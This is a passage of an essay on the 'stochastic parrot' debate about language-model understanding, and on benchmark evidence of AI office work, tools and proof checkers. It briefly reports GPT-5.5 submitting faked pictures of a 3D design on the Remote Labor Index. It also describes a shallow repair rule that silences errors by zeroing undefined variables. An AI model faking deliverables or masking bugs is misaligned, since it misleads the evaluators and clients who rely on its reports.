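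Levesque makes the case with a second book, which has a 10 × 10 table of single-digit sums and rules for working down each column and carrying to the next. It is no bigger than a pamphlet but covers all 10²⁰⁰ lists. He argues that when there are too many answers to store, the only way to produce them is to take the numbers apart, work on the parts and combine the results. Any procedure that does this and extends easily to other lists is addition, however odd it looks.

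Some of Searle's critics applied the same thought to conversation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarizes their reply in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). They agree that a giant lookup table wouldn't understand anything, but say that it also couldn't exist. They argue that we could explain how a compact program managed to converse only by supposing that it contained representations of abstract concepts and some capacity to reason. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting, but he is reluctant to conclude that a program could be conscious because it is small.

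This argument has a gap, because a system can also generalise by shallow rules. For example, a Python program might count orders with the line `count = count + 1` but never give `count` a starting value. Python stops and reports that the name `count` is not defined. A system that always responds to this message by setting the missing name to zero would repair the program correctly, and it would do the same for private code that no model has been trained on.

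Suppose another program adds up sales in a variable called `total`, but a typing error makes its last line print `totl`. The error message and the repair have the same form as before. The system sets `totl` to zero, the error disappears, and the program reports sales of 0. In both cases the rule worked on unseen code in the sense that it stopped the crash, but it did not depend on what either program was for.

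The size argument doesn't rule out shortcuts. A network with 4 × 10¹³ bits has no room for every table, but it has room for about 40 billion rules of 1,000 bits each. Levesque's sums are a favourable case for the argument because random digits have few patterns that a shortcut could exploit. Ordinary software is full of repeated situations, and shortcuts that fit them could handle much of the work. To tell shortcuts from real procedures, a tester needs something like the altered sales tables, or problems in an invented language.

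The LessWrong post that separates seven parrot claims treats its version of the surface-pattern claim as the one that evidence can most clearly refute. It cautiously judges that claim badly weakened and perhaps close to refuted. Its evidence against the claim is studies that found partly coherent internal models of a subject, and expert-level work in fields such as research mathematics, where a computer can check a proof line by line. It also points out that evolution optimised human brains, so an ability isn't fake just because optimisation produced it.

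An informal experiment with nonsense sentences provides some evidence against the simplest surface-pattern account. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, the psychologist Gary Lupyan (2025) describes asking people and GPT-5 to write sentences that were grammatical but as meaningless as possible, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". Other participants rated the two sets as about equally meaningless and were about equally good at guessing whether a person or a model had written them.

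Those words don't normally appear together, but each is in a position where the grammar allows its part of speech. If GPT-5 can write such sentences on request, it has a more abstract pattern to work from than which words usually appear together. This counts against the narrow version of the surface-pattern claim. It is less of a problem for the broad version, which allows long and intricate patterns. Also, information about which words usually appear together is most of what a model needs to avoid combining them.

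### Calculators and the missing premise

If the fourth step succeeds, the model represents the table. So does a spreadsheet program, in the sense given above, since it holds 120 in a cell and its total changes when the 120 changes. A pocket calculator can add numbers that nobody has added before. Both meet the first four steps, at least for sums, but hardly anyone credits them with understanding. If understanding were only a matter of producing right answers to new problems, the calculator would understand arithmetic.

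A defender of the argument could accept that a calculator understands a little. A more attractive reply is that a calculator has only a few fixed abilities, and a person has to do everything else. The person reads the question, decides that it is about North, finds the right rows and notices that one of them says "north". A language model can do much of this work too. On this reply, understanding is a wide range of connected abilities. Piper suggests something similar when she says that the best way to predict what Claude will do on nearly any computer task is to ask what a very smart, motivated person would do. Another commenter thought this went too far and asked whether she would give Claude Code a credit card to book her flights and hotels.

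The reply answers the calculator example, but correct totals are no longer enough, and the defender now needs evidence that the model's abilities are broad. Such evidence would not satisfy someone who thinks meaning requires a link to things outside language, because the additional abilities would still involve only symbols.

Levesque insists that a person who memorises the pamphlet really knows how to add, but he grants that this person may never have heard of addition and needn't connect the marks with numbers. This is know-how, and a supporter of the no-meaning claim can accept both points.

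Lupyan supplies the missing premise for language: "What counts is use!" He is answering linguists who faulted ChatGPT for failing to draw a correct tree diagram of a difficult sentence. He replies that his five-year-old can't draw one either but is a highly competent user of language. For Lupyan, the point of knowing a language is to do things with it, such as working out what other people are thinking or getting them to cooperate.

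This answers those linguists well, because failing to describe a skill is poor evidence of lacking it. It answers Bender and Koller less well, because they asked what words are connected to.

Lupyan also asks whether the 800 million people then using ChatGPT every week are all dupes who can't tell competent language from parroting. As an argument from popularity, this is weak, because vast numbers of people relied on calculators and search engines without anyone concluding that these tools understood sums or questions.

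Lupyan's better point is that users' judgement counts as evidence, because people have a lifetime's practice at recognising competent speech. But "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) argues that readers find meaning in fluent text whether or not anyone put it there, so we would expect users to have the same impression even if language models are parrots. Users of structured output can also check it, for example by comparing a total with the receipts, and their trust is stronger evidence if more of them do this.

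Lupyan ends with a short story by Terry Bisson in which bears discover fire. One could insist that the bears' fire isn't real, or change one's mind about bears. Heat is enough to prove that a fire is real. The comparison is apt if the effects of language are also enough to prove that it is real, which is the point the two sides dispute.

### Attacking the definition

In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, SE Gyges argues that Bender and Koller's definition of meaning already contains their conclusion. Other theories hold that meaning lies at least partly in patterns of use, or in an expression's role in inference and action. On those theories, the fifth step needs little extra argument.

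Gyges adds that much of language is about language. A lawyer interpreting a statute is talking about a text, and people don't learn group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, through touch. Much structured work is similar. The spreadsheet formula `=B2+B4`, for example, refers to other cells. It is hard to say what the model is missing in such cases. The point is weaker for the word "North" at the top of a sales report, which refers to a place whether or not the arithmetic depends on it.

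A definition isn't wrong just because it has rivals, and Gyges does little to establish that the rivals are right. The essay also says that no observation could falsify the argument about meaning, but later says that the theory "has been falsified in every possible way", and these can't both be true of the same claim.

Usefulness can count against the claim that language models produce text without reference to its meaning, and against Bender and Koller's prediction that systems trained on text would fail at practical problems. Against the prediction, Gyges cites an early version of GPT-4, reportedly trained only on text, that was asked to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It proposed laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid and placing the laptop on top.

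Gyges also cites a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues, which found that networks trained only on text and networks trained only on images develop similar internal representations, and that the similarity increases as the networks get larger. This suggests that text carries a good deal of information about how the world is arranged, which is a problem for the surface-pattern claim. It is weaker evidence of a link to the world, because representations can match without being tied to the things they represent, just as two maps of a town can agree in every detail without identifying the town.

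Gyges's most direct reply to the no-meaning claim is that current models no longer learn from text alone. That reply doesn't depend on the models being useful. Gyges appeals to usefulness when discussing politics, arguing that a critic who denies that the systems work can't explain why students hand in essays written by them, or why anyone should worry about governments using them for surveillance.

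### Reasoning without understanding

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (2026), the applied ethicist Hendrik Kempt and the language technology researcher Alon Lavie reject the parrot metaphor for today's reasoning models without adopting the fifth step. They think the metaphor suited earlier models, and they accept that reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought, still lack understanding, grounding and common sense. But these models can try an approach, detect a mistake in what they have written and try another. Unlike parrots, they "gain information from their own utterances". Kempt and Lavie count the ability to solve problems or produce new information as reasoning, even if it is purely behavioural, so they conclude that a good enough simulation of reasoning counts as reasoning.

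A system could learn from text it wrote itself, because having information is different from being able to get at it, and working on paper helps people get at what they already have. Aaronson discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, but few can readily name the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content.

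A model adding a long column of numbers can write down each subtotal, which then becomes part of its input for the next step. Kempt and Lavie cite a mathematical result that networks of this kind can solve a strictly larger class of problems with intermediate steps than without.

Feedback alone can't separate these models from parrots, though, because every language model that generates text, including those of 2021, takes its own output back as input one token at a time. The new feature must be that the written steps improve the answer, and even then the words may not be the cause of the improvement. Kempt and Lavie mention experiments in which a model did just as well with meaningless filler as with written reasoning, but failed when it had neither. In those cases the model needed the extra computation but not the sentences. Kempt and Lavie also admit that the process is brittle, since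 one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

A critic could object that they have defined "reasoning" by behaviour, just as the fifth step defines "understanding". This would probably not bother them, because they want to ask whether a model's reasoning is human-level rather than whether it is human-like. Correct work on a new table is direct evidence about that.

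## The view that the competence is real but is not human understanding

Like Kempt and Lavie, several other writers reject both "mere parrot" and "it understands as we do", but they disagree about the alternative. None of them discusses sales tables, yet each view implies something about which totals a model should get right and which wrong.

### Doing the right thing without knowing why

In 1868, a critic named MacKenzie complained that on Darwin's theory one could make "a perfect and beautiful machine" without knowing how to make it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), thought the complaint accurately summarised Darwin's discovery, and that Alan Turing had discovered something similar about arithmetic. "Computers" used to be people, many with degrees in mathematics, who knew what arithmetic was. Turing realised that they didn't need to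 know this, because a machine that responds only to the symbol in front of it and to its own current state can calculate perfectly.

Dennett's examples from nature also show competence without comprehension. The larva of the caddis fly makes a food sieve that looks much like a lobster trap, and there are good reasons for the design of both. People who make lobster traps know the reasons, but neither the larva nor natural selection represents them anywhere. A cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, but it doesn't know what the pushing is for.

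If training has given a language model this kind of competence, the model should total ordinary sales tables correctly but make mistakes when the usual routine no longer serves its purpose. Suppose a note under the table explains that North's customers paid for February's orders in January, and that both months' figures include those orders. The purpose of a total is to count each sale once, so the correct answer is now 120, but adding the North rows still gives 200. One such error would prove little, since a tired clerk could make it too. But if a model handled many such cases correctly, and could explain which amounts it left out and why, the comparison to a cuckoo chick would be hard to defend.

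Dennett himself wrote that, as competence grows, the claim that it involves no comprehension at all "sounds less and less persuasive". He thought comprehension came in degrees and saw no principled way to say how much people must know to understand their own concepts.

He was harsher about the AI of his day. In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), he warned that people always credit useful machines with too much understanding, and that the real danger was "clueless machines" with authority far beyond their competence. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019), he called AI "parasitic on human intelligence" because it extracted patterns from what people had made and could not yet reflect on its own thinking or goals. His main example was Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Reasoning models that catch and correct their own mistakes now do part of what he found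 missing, though this is much less than questioning whether a task is the right one to do.

In *What are large language models doing?* (2024), Keith Frankish applies another of Dennett's ideas to language models. The idea is that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it has them, and can't feasibly predict it as well in another way. Frankish chose this standard because it is generous to the models, but he still concluded that they have only a limited range of mental states and perform only one type of intentional action (action done for a reason).

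The approach rules out attributing more than the behaviour requires. Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat has a belief, but not that it believes the room is too hot, because it can't tell rooms from anything else. At most it believes that "the something is too something". By the same rule, a model that answers 200 whether the label is "North" or "Blue" has grouped the right rows, but that total is no reason to think it has a belief about a region. Sensible advice on which region's shops should stock snow shovels would be a better reason.

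### What the training objective leaves open

The comparison with evolution also suggests a reply to the popular argument that language models are parrots because a system trained to predict the next word can do nothing deeper than that. Natural selection favours whatever traits help organisms reproduce, and that process produced organs as complex as eyes. Similarly, a training objective determines which outputs are rewarded, but many different mechanisms may produce those outputs.

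Lin also argues that the pre-training objective does not set the limit of what a product built on a model can do, because later training changes the weights, and tools turn next-token prediction into a way of choosing actions. His example is GeneGPT, which connects Codex, a model for writing code, to the online databases of an American biotechnology centre. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

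The example shows that pre-training doesn't limit the system's performance, but it is weak evidence about the model, because the facts came from the databases. The point about further training matters more for the parrot claim, since that training alters the model itself. Even so, Lin's argument only removes a reason for thinking these systems must be incompetent. One still has to test whether they are competent at a given task.

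Lin calls the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks "functional understanding", and thinks that current models have a good deal of it in limited domains. He denies that they have human-like understanding, which he ties to a body, continued learning and a stable internal state. A model with functional understanding of the sales table should be able to total it, name North's weaker month, draw a chart, and notice if someone has swapped the headings "Month" and "Sales". A model that produced perfect totals but failed at the other tasks would not have functional understanding. Lin would also expect results to depend on the setup, so a model might fail on a table of 4,000 rows by itself but handle it easily with an interpreter.

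### Modelling language and nothing else

In *Language Models Model Language* (2025), Łukasz Borchmann, a researcher at the data company Snowflake, thinks both sides have inherited a bad theory of language. He follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak (1924–2016), who defined language as everything people say and write. Most linguists had looked instead for an abstract system behind the texts, or for a mental grammar. Mańczak thought that frequency of use was the main force shaping language, and that a rule is just a very frequent pattern. For example, the Latin for 17 was "seven-ten", but the Latin for 18 was "two-from-twenty". Almost all the Romance languages replaced the subtractive form with one modelled on the more common pattern, such as the Italian *diciotto*, "ten-and-eight".

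Mańczak also held that linguists should test an analysis by building something from it, as chemists confirmed what water is made of by making it from hydrogen and oxygen. Borchmann argues that language models, which learn from the statistics of text, pass this test, and that grammars in the tradition of Noam Chomsky never did. This success doesn't prove that frequency is the whole explanation, because a network trained on frequencies may develop mechanisms that do something other than track them.

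Borchmann's view of meaning is close to the theories that Gyges sets against Bender and Koller. Borchmann says that using the word "justice" correctly requires only mastering its relations to "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of other words. He considers it irrelevant whether this amounts to human-like understanding, just as nobody asks whether a calculator understands what "1+2" truly means.

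Mańczak accepted one exception that poses a problem for this argument. A dictionary has to leave a few words undefined to avoid circular definitions, and Bender and Koller could ask how a model learns what those words mean. Borchmann mentions a possible answer from Mandelkern and Linzen. They argue that the people who used the words in the training text already linked them to the world, so the main issue is whether a model counts as a member of their speech community.

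Borchmann concludes that models are imperfect because they "*only* model language". For the sales table, this suggests that a model will do well with common layouts and wordings, and worse with rarer ones. Also, if every document recorded a February sale that never took place, a model couldn't discover the error, but neither could an accountant who had only those documents. If accuracy stayed the same however rare the layout was, that would count against the emphasis on frequency.

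Arithmetic is a harder case for him than grammar. Mańczak observed that an error in language becomes the norm once enough people make it. But if everyone started writing that 120 + 80 = 210, the sum would still be 200. A system that only modelled text should therefore repeat widespread mistakes, such as a faulty tax formula that thousands of websites have copied. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards counteracts this, because a program marks the popular wrong answer as wrong. "Only models language" describes a network that has only been pre-trained fairly well, but it is less accurate for the models people now use on spreadsheets.

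### Several kinds of understanding

In a 2022 survey of 480 natural language processing researchers, 51% said that a model trained only on text could someday understand language in some non-trivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) report this result in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* and suggest that there may be more than one kind of understanding.

They first warn that models can use spurious cues to raise their test scores. BERT did nearly as well as people on a test of reasoning about arguments, but no better than chance once other researchers changed the test so that words such as "not" no longer hinted at the answer.

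Mitchell and Krakauer contrast such shortcuts with human understanding, which they say relies on compact models of what causes what. Their example is astronomy, which moved from Ptolemy's many circles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's account of gravity. But they also suggest that if an enormous set of correlations could do everything human understanding does, it might make little sense to call the correlations "spurious". They propose that such a system could have a new mode of understanding, better adapted to some problems than ours and worse to others. Large statistical models would do best on problems that need vast amounts of recorded knowledge, and people would do best on problems where knowledge is scarce but causal mechanisms are strong.

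If the proposal is right, models given the sales table should succeed with any familiar kind of report. They should struggle with a new accounting scheme that comes with only two worked examples, or with estimating what North would have sold in February if a bridge closure had not kept customers away. If models learned the new scheme from two examples as readily as accountants do, this division between what models and people do well would be wrong. It already looks doubtful in mathematics, where a few principles matter more than a mass of recorded facts and where models now do expert-level research.

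### Can "another kind of understanding" be wrong?

The main objection to this view is that it may fit any result. If a model totals a table correctly, a defender can say that it understands the table in its own way, and if it fails because someone renamed a column, the defender can say that this is how its kind of understanding works. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Mitchell and Krakauer neither define understanding nor explain how to evaluate it, and without that their proposal is hard to refute.

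In this view's defence, people do make the opposite mistake of dismissing an ability because a machine doesn't achieve it in a recognisably human way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as one form of "anthropocentric bias". Warning against the bias doesn't provide a way to test a system, but *Understanding Is a Process* recommends a series of tests for successes and failures along different dimensions of understanding, so that a system can pass some and fail others.

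In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) look for such dimensions inside the network. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and divide it into three tiers: having concepts, keeping track of facts, and grasping the principles that unify the facts. For each tier, they describe experiments that could have had negative results.

On this account, a model has a concept if a pattern in its internal activity (a "feature") occurs in response to one thing, however the input presents it, and if the pattern affects what the model does. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. The feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When they fixed the feature at ten times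 its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

The evidence about facts comes from the board game Othello, in which a single move can turn over many discs. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. Even when they withheld a quarter of all possible games from training, the model made legal moves in those games. They then trained probes, small separate networks that predict the state of each square from the model's internal activity. Simple probes did badly, but more complex ones had error rates as low as 1.7%. Nanda and colleagues later got nearly perfect results with simple probes by classifying discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white".

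Reading a board off the network isn't enough to show that the model uses it. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a sceptic who points out that a climate model contains jet streams in the same sense, because they can be worked out from its state, but doesn't understand them. Researchers also have a lot of freedom to try another description when the first one fails, as the switch from colours to "mine" and "yours" shows. The better evidence is that when each team changed the model's internal record of a disc, the model made moves that were legal only on the altered board.

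For principles, Beckmann and Queloz rely mainly on a small network that learned a general method for addition on a circle, as on a clock face, which researchers confirmed by disabling parts of it. All three kinds of experiment could be adapted to the sales table:

| Tier | Expected success | Experiment on the network | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | "North", "north" and the Spanish "Norte" all count as one region | Suppress the feature for North | The model still groups the three labels |
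| Facts | The total becomes 210 when the user corrects February from 80 to 90 | Change the internal record of February to 90 | The answer stays at 200 |
| Principles | Totals of random tables are right | Disable the supposed adding mechanism | The totals are still right |

A model could do well on one row of this table and badly on another. It might find every North entry but only guess at the sum, or add perfectly but lose track of the correction. The tiers therefore rule out some results, which the phrase "another kind of understanding" does not do on its own. The experiments still need care, because a network may have a second mechanism that takes over when researchers disable the first.

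Such duplication is common, according to Beckmann and Queloz, who describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms running in parallel, from memorised text and crude shortcuts to general principles. Even the Othello model seemed to rely less on its board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were good enough. In another experiment, researchers found a mechanism that handled the logic of syllogisms correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to the content could override it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples when its premises were absurd, such as "All vegetations are institutions". By analogy, a model might total North's sales correctly when the amounts are plausible for a corner shop, but make more mistakes when the table lists three billion umbrellas sold there in February.

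Merullo and colleagues separated some of these mechanisms by measuring how much a network's average error grows when its weights change slightly. Changing weights that matter for many inputs raises the average a lot, while changing weights that matter for only a few barely affects it. Removing the weights with little effect on the average suppressed the network's ability to recite text word for word and answer questions from memory, but largely preserved its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a supplied text. Finding the North rows in a user's table requires answering a question about supplied text, so the network should largely keep this ability, but it should be much worse at recalling a table from a tutorial.

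None of these findings would persuade a follower of Searle. They wouldn't satisfy Bender and Koller either, because Beckmann and Queloz's definition of understanding doesn't require a link to the world.

The mixture of mechanisms is also a problem for the argument from usefulness. Beckmann and Queloz say that even broad success can't show whether a model relies on a few unifying principles or many shortcuts. This is too strong for a narrow task such as totalling random tables, where shortcuts soon fail. It is more plausible for ordinary office work, where the same few kinds of report recur every month and a model may use a shortcut for years before it is given a table on which the shortcut fails.

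## What the systems achieve and how much they owe to tools and checks

As of late 2026, the best scores on tests of office work range from 12% to about 75%. The tests differ in difficulty and in what counts as success, so people can cite scores to support calling language models either useful or useless.

### Part marks and finished jobs

The highest of these scores comes from APEX-Agents, one of the tests in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Systems use Google's office software to do multi-hour tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 75.5% (±4.7 points), so it isn't clearly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5%.

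Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on the work of their employer, the research group Epoch AI. In February, a colleague had tried to hand his job over to AI, but the AI failed every task. By October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% on a larger set of tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects.

That 65% is the share of a marking scheme that the models satisfied, not the share of jobs that were ready to use. Suppose a job has ten requirements and a model meets each with a probability of 0.65, independently of the others. It will meet all ten only 0.65¹⁰ of the time, or about 1.3%. Real requirements tend to be met or missed together, so the true share of fully completed jobs would be higher, but part marks can still make a system look much closer to replacing a worker than it is.

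The 12% comes from a test that its makers designed to be hard. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect AI to earn the most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and reported 12% for the best model at the start of November. A later update, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, says they built the 206 tasks with 14 specialised companies. It criticises OpenAI's older test, GDPval, for choosing fields by their share of the economy.

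GDPval, released in September 2025, tests AI models on work tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and say which is better. In the first results, the best model matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons, and by December 2025 OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. Those models are now old. The test's design somewhat favours the models, because each task is clearly specified and comes with the files it needs, whereas office workers spend much of their day finding out what the task is.

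The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring whether a customer would pay for an AI's work. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the "automation rate" as the share of projects where evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good.

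When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports comparisons from Anthropic in which Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November, against roughly 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best system still fails on most of the projects, but its success rate is more than 16 times that of the best system a year earlier.

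Only some of the projects in the index, such as data analysis and web applications, are structured tasks. Others are in architecture, animation and audio, where no program can mark the result, so failures there are poor evidence about how a model handles structured work such as tables.

Tests on spreadsheets and databases are closer to the sales table. SpreadsheetBench, from 2024, uses 912 questions from Excel help forums. It runs each solution on several versions of the spreadsheet with different values, much like changing North's January sales from 120 to 135. BIRD, from 2023, gives the model a database and a question in English, and the model has to write a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. A program runs this query and a correct one, then compares the results. A faulty query can pass this check by luck. For example, a query that ignores the spelling "north" still gives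 the right total if that spelling doesn't appear in the database.

Usage is another kind of evidence. Between April and November 2026, OpenAI's business users increased their weekly requests to its most advanced models by a factor of 3.5 per active user, according to OpenAI's economists, as reported by Newsroom America. People probably wouldn't keep sending more work to systems that never helped, but the figure includes requests that got bad answers and repeated attempts at the same task.

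### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's coding agents completed research tasks from its own staff without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports.

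The success rate depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. Such a change could raise the overall success rate a lot even if the agents had not improved. If a third of a team's delegated tasks were monitoring and the rest were serving code, those two rates would give an overall success rate of 43%. If monitoring grew to two-thirds, the overall rate would be 61%. Agents also become more useful when researchers learn what to delegate, but that gain comes from the researchers' learning.

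The staff value the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. In interviews, some also complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor judgement in research. These attitudes are compatible because a researcher who can tell in ten minutes whether an agent has done three hours' work gains from a success rate of 46%, and would still gain from a much lower one.

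The Rundown AI also describes a different measure, used by Anthropic. The company estimates that Claude "led" less than 1% of its AI research and development in February and 26% by August. Claude counts as leading a task when it does most of the work after a broad prompt, with people supervising. The measure relies partly on ratings by Claude itself, which is a reason to treat the exact percentage with caution.

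### The equipment behind a score

The system that scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index had tools and a reviewer, not just a language model and a project description. According to The Decoder, each model behind the July results worked through a coding harness such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, on a virtual computer with more than 30 professional applications, including the 3D program Blender. It had up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision.

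The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, thinks this critic turned extra spending into better work, according to 新智元. 新智元 also reports that Fable 5 had a spending limit of $150 per project because its tokens cost more, while the other models had a limit of $50.

So the 16.1% is the result of a model working with software, time, money and a critic. Lin recommends always specifying the tools and surrounding software when describing what a model can do. This is sound advice for both sides of the parrot dispute, since an enthusiast may credit the model with what the tools and software did, and a sceptic may test the model without them and conclude that nothing works.

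The equipment doesn't explain the whole score, though. In July, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% with the same kind of computer and a critic of their own. The larger budget may account for some of Fable 5's lead. But if the applications were mainly responsible for the results, we would expect the three scores to be much closer together.

### How a system totals a column with code

Suppose the sales table is in a file. February's row for North says "north", and someone has entered South's February sales as "200 est." because the figure is an estimate. A user asks for North's total. A system with a code interpreter might go through these steps:

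1. The harness gives the model the request, the name of the file and instructions for using the interpreter. The table itself isn't in the model's input yet.
2. The model writes a line of Python that prints the first few rows. The harness runs it and adds the rows to the sequence.
3. The model works out which column holds the regions and which the amounts. It also has to decide whether "north" means North. It then writes a short program:

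```
north = table[table["Region"].str.lower() == "north"]
print(north["Sales"].sum())
```

4. The interpreter prints 12080. Because "200 est." isn't a number, Python's usual software for tables has stored the whole column as text, and "adding" the texts 120 and 80 joins them end to end.
5. No error message appears. The model has to notice that two amounts of around 100 can't add up to 12,080, find the cause, turn North's amounts into numbers and run the program again. This time the interpreter prints 200.
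6. The model writes the reply. A careful one would mention that it counted "north" as North.

The interpreter carried out both programs exactly, including the useless one. The model did the rest: it read the request, chose the columns, dealt with the odd spelling, and rejected a result that made no sense. With a tidy file, most of these difficulties disappear and a stock line of code from a tutorial is enough. We therefore learn more about the model from a correct total when the data is messier.

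A little arithmetic separates the two contributions. Let s be the probability that the model selects the right rows, and a the probability that it gets a single addition right. With n additions to do and no interpreter, the chance of a correct total is

s × aⁿ

With the interpreter, the chance of success is roughly s, provided the model writes the program as reliably as it selects rows. If s = 0.9, a = 0.999 and n = 2,000, the model succeeds about 12% of the time without the interpreter and 90% with it. The model is equally good at working out what the user wants in both cases, so the 12% score understates that ability. The 90% score doesn't reflect how bad the model is at long sums, because the interpreter does the arithmetic.

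An interpreter does not raise s, and tools do not help with every kind of work. In experiments on document editing, basic tools did not reduce the damage that models did to the files.

### Looking things up: GeneGPT

Tools can make a very large difference. In Lin's example, GeneGPT scored 0.83, while models without its tools scored 0.44 at most. These systems date from 2023 and are now outdated, but the size of the gap still makes the experiment a clear example.

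To build GeneGPT, Qiao Jin and colleagues gave the language model Codex a description of the databases and a few worked examples. When Codex wrote the web address for a database query, the software paused the model, fetched the result, added it to the text and let the model continue. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which scored 0.44, also had a tool of a kind, since it could search the web. ChatGPT without a search engine scored 0.12.

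The low scores are weak evidence that those models were parrots. Many of the questions tested facts that nobody can work out by reasoning, such as the official symbol of a gene with several names, so a good biologist without a database would also do badly.

The high score is weak evidence against the parrot view. Codex had to turn each question into the right query, and sometimes use the result of one query in the next. But questions of the same kind shared the same wording, so it could often copy the query from a worked example and put in the new gene's name. A system that only followed surface patterns might have done as well. To find out whether Codex did more than that, one would have to ask for the same facts in unfamiliar words, or ask questions that need a combination of queries absent from the examples.

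### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the extreme case of a task with a checker. The Rundown AI reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. Many of the proofs came with formal versions, in which a computer can check every step.

Lean is a widely used language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its small central program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and what has already been proved. The check does not depend on who wrote the step or why.

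The value of such a checker is easy to calculate. Let p be the probability that a proposed answer is right, and f the probability that the checker accepts a wrong one. If the checker accepts every right answer, then the probability that an accepted answer is right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If the checker never accepts a wrong answer (f = 0), every accepted answer is right, as long as the source is sometimes right (p > 0). This holds whether the source is a genius, a parrot or a random number generator. With an imperfect checker, the quality of the source still matters. For example, if the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers and the source is right once in 1,000 attempts, an accepted answer has about a 9% chance of being right.

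People still have to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem. They can do this without reading the proof, which is usually far longer than the statement.

Errors are easier to miss in ordinary mathematical writing than in proofs checked by Lean. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others the day after its October release, according to The Rundown AI. Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof that depended on a wrong sign.

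Most office work has no checker as good as either of these. In a trial on the Remote Labor Index, AI evaluators used in place of humans overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold, 新智元 reports. Even if they passed every acceptable project, nearly two-thirds of the projects they passed were unacceptable. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of its design. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right software and inspecting its shape.

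Having a perfect checker doesn't explain how a system found a proof. Suppose a formal proof has 100,000 lines of ten tokens each, with only two plausible choices for each token. There would be 2 to the power of a million possible texts, a number with more than 300,000 digits. A machine that wrote texts at random and checked each one with Lean would in practice never find the proof.

Lean can also give feedback during the proof, which makes the search far easier. If this feedback could show after each line whether that line was right, the machine would have to try at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of each line. Just over 100 million attempts would then be enough for the whole proof, which a computer could make quickly.

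Lean can confirm that a line is valid but not that it brings the proof closer to the theorem, and endless valid lines lead nowhere near it. Someone or something has to choose intermediate results that are worth proving. Lean's checks can't account for those choices, and neither can copying a finished proof if nobody has proved the theorem before, although a model may reuse pieces of older proofs.

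### Does a tool hide a weakness or reveal a skill?

Someone who still thinks of language models as parrots could take all this as support. The interpreter adds the numbers, the database stores the information and Lean rejects the mistakes, so the system looks competent because other programs make up for what the model lacks. On this reading, the more tools a system needs, the weaker its success is as evidence about the model. Mitchell exempts wider AI systems from the parrot description, which fits this reading well.

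The parrot view is right about the work that the tools do. A correct total from a model with a code interpreter isn't evidence that the model itself can add, and GeneGPT's answers weren't evidence that Codex knew any genetics.

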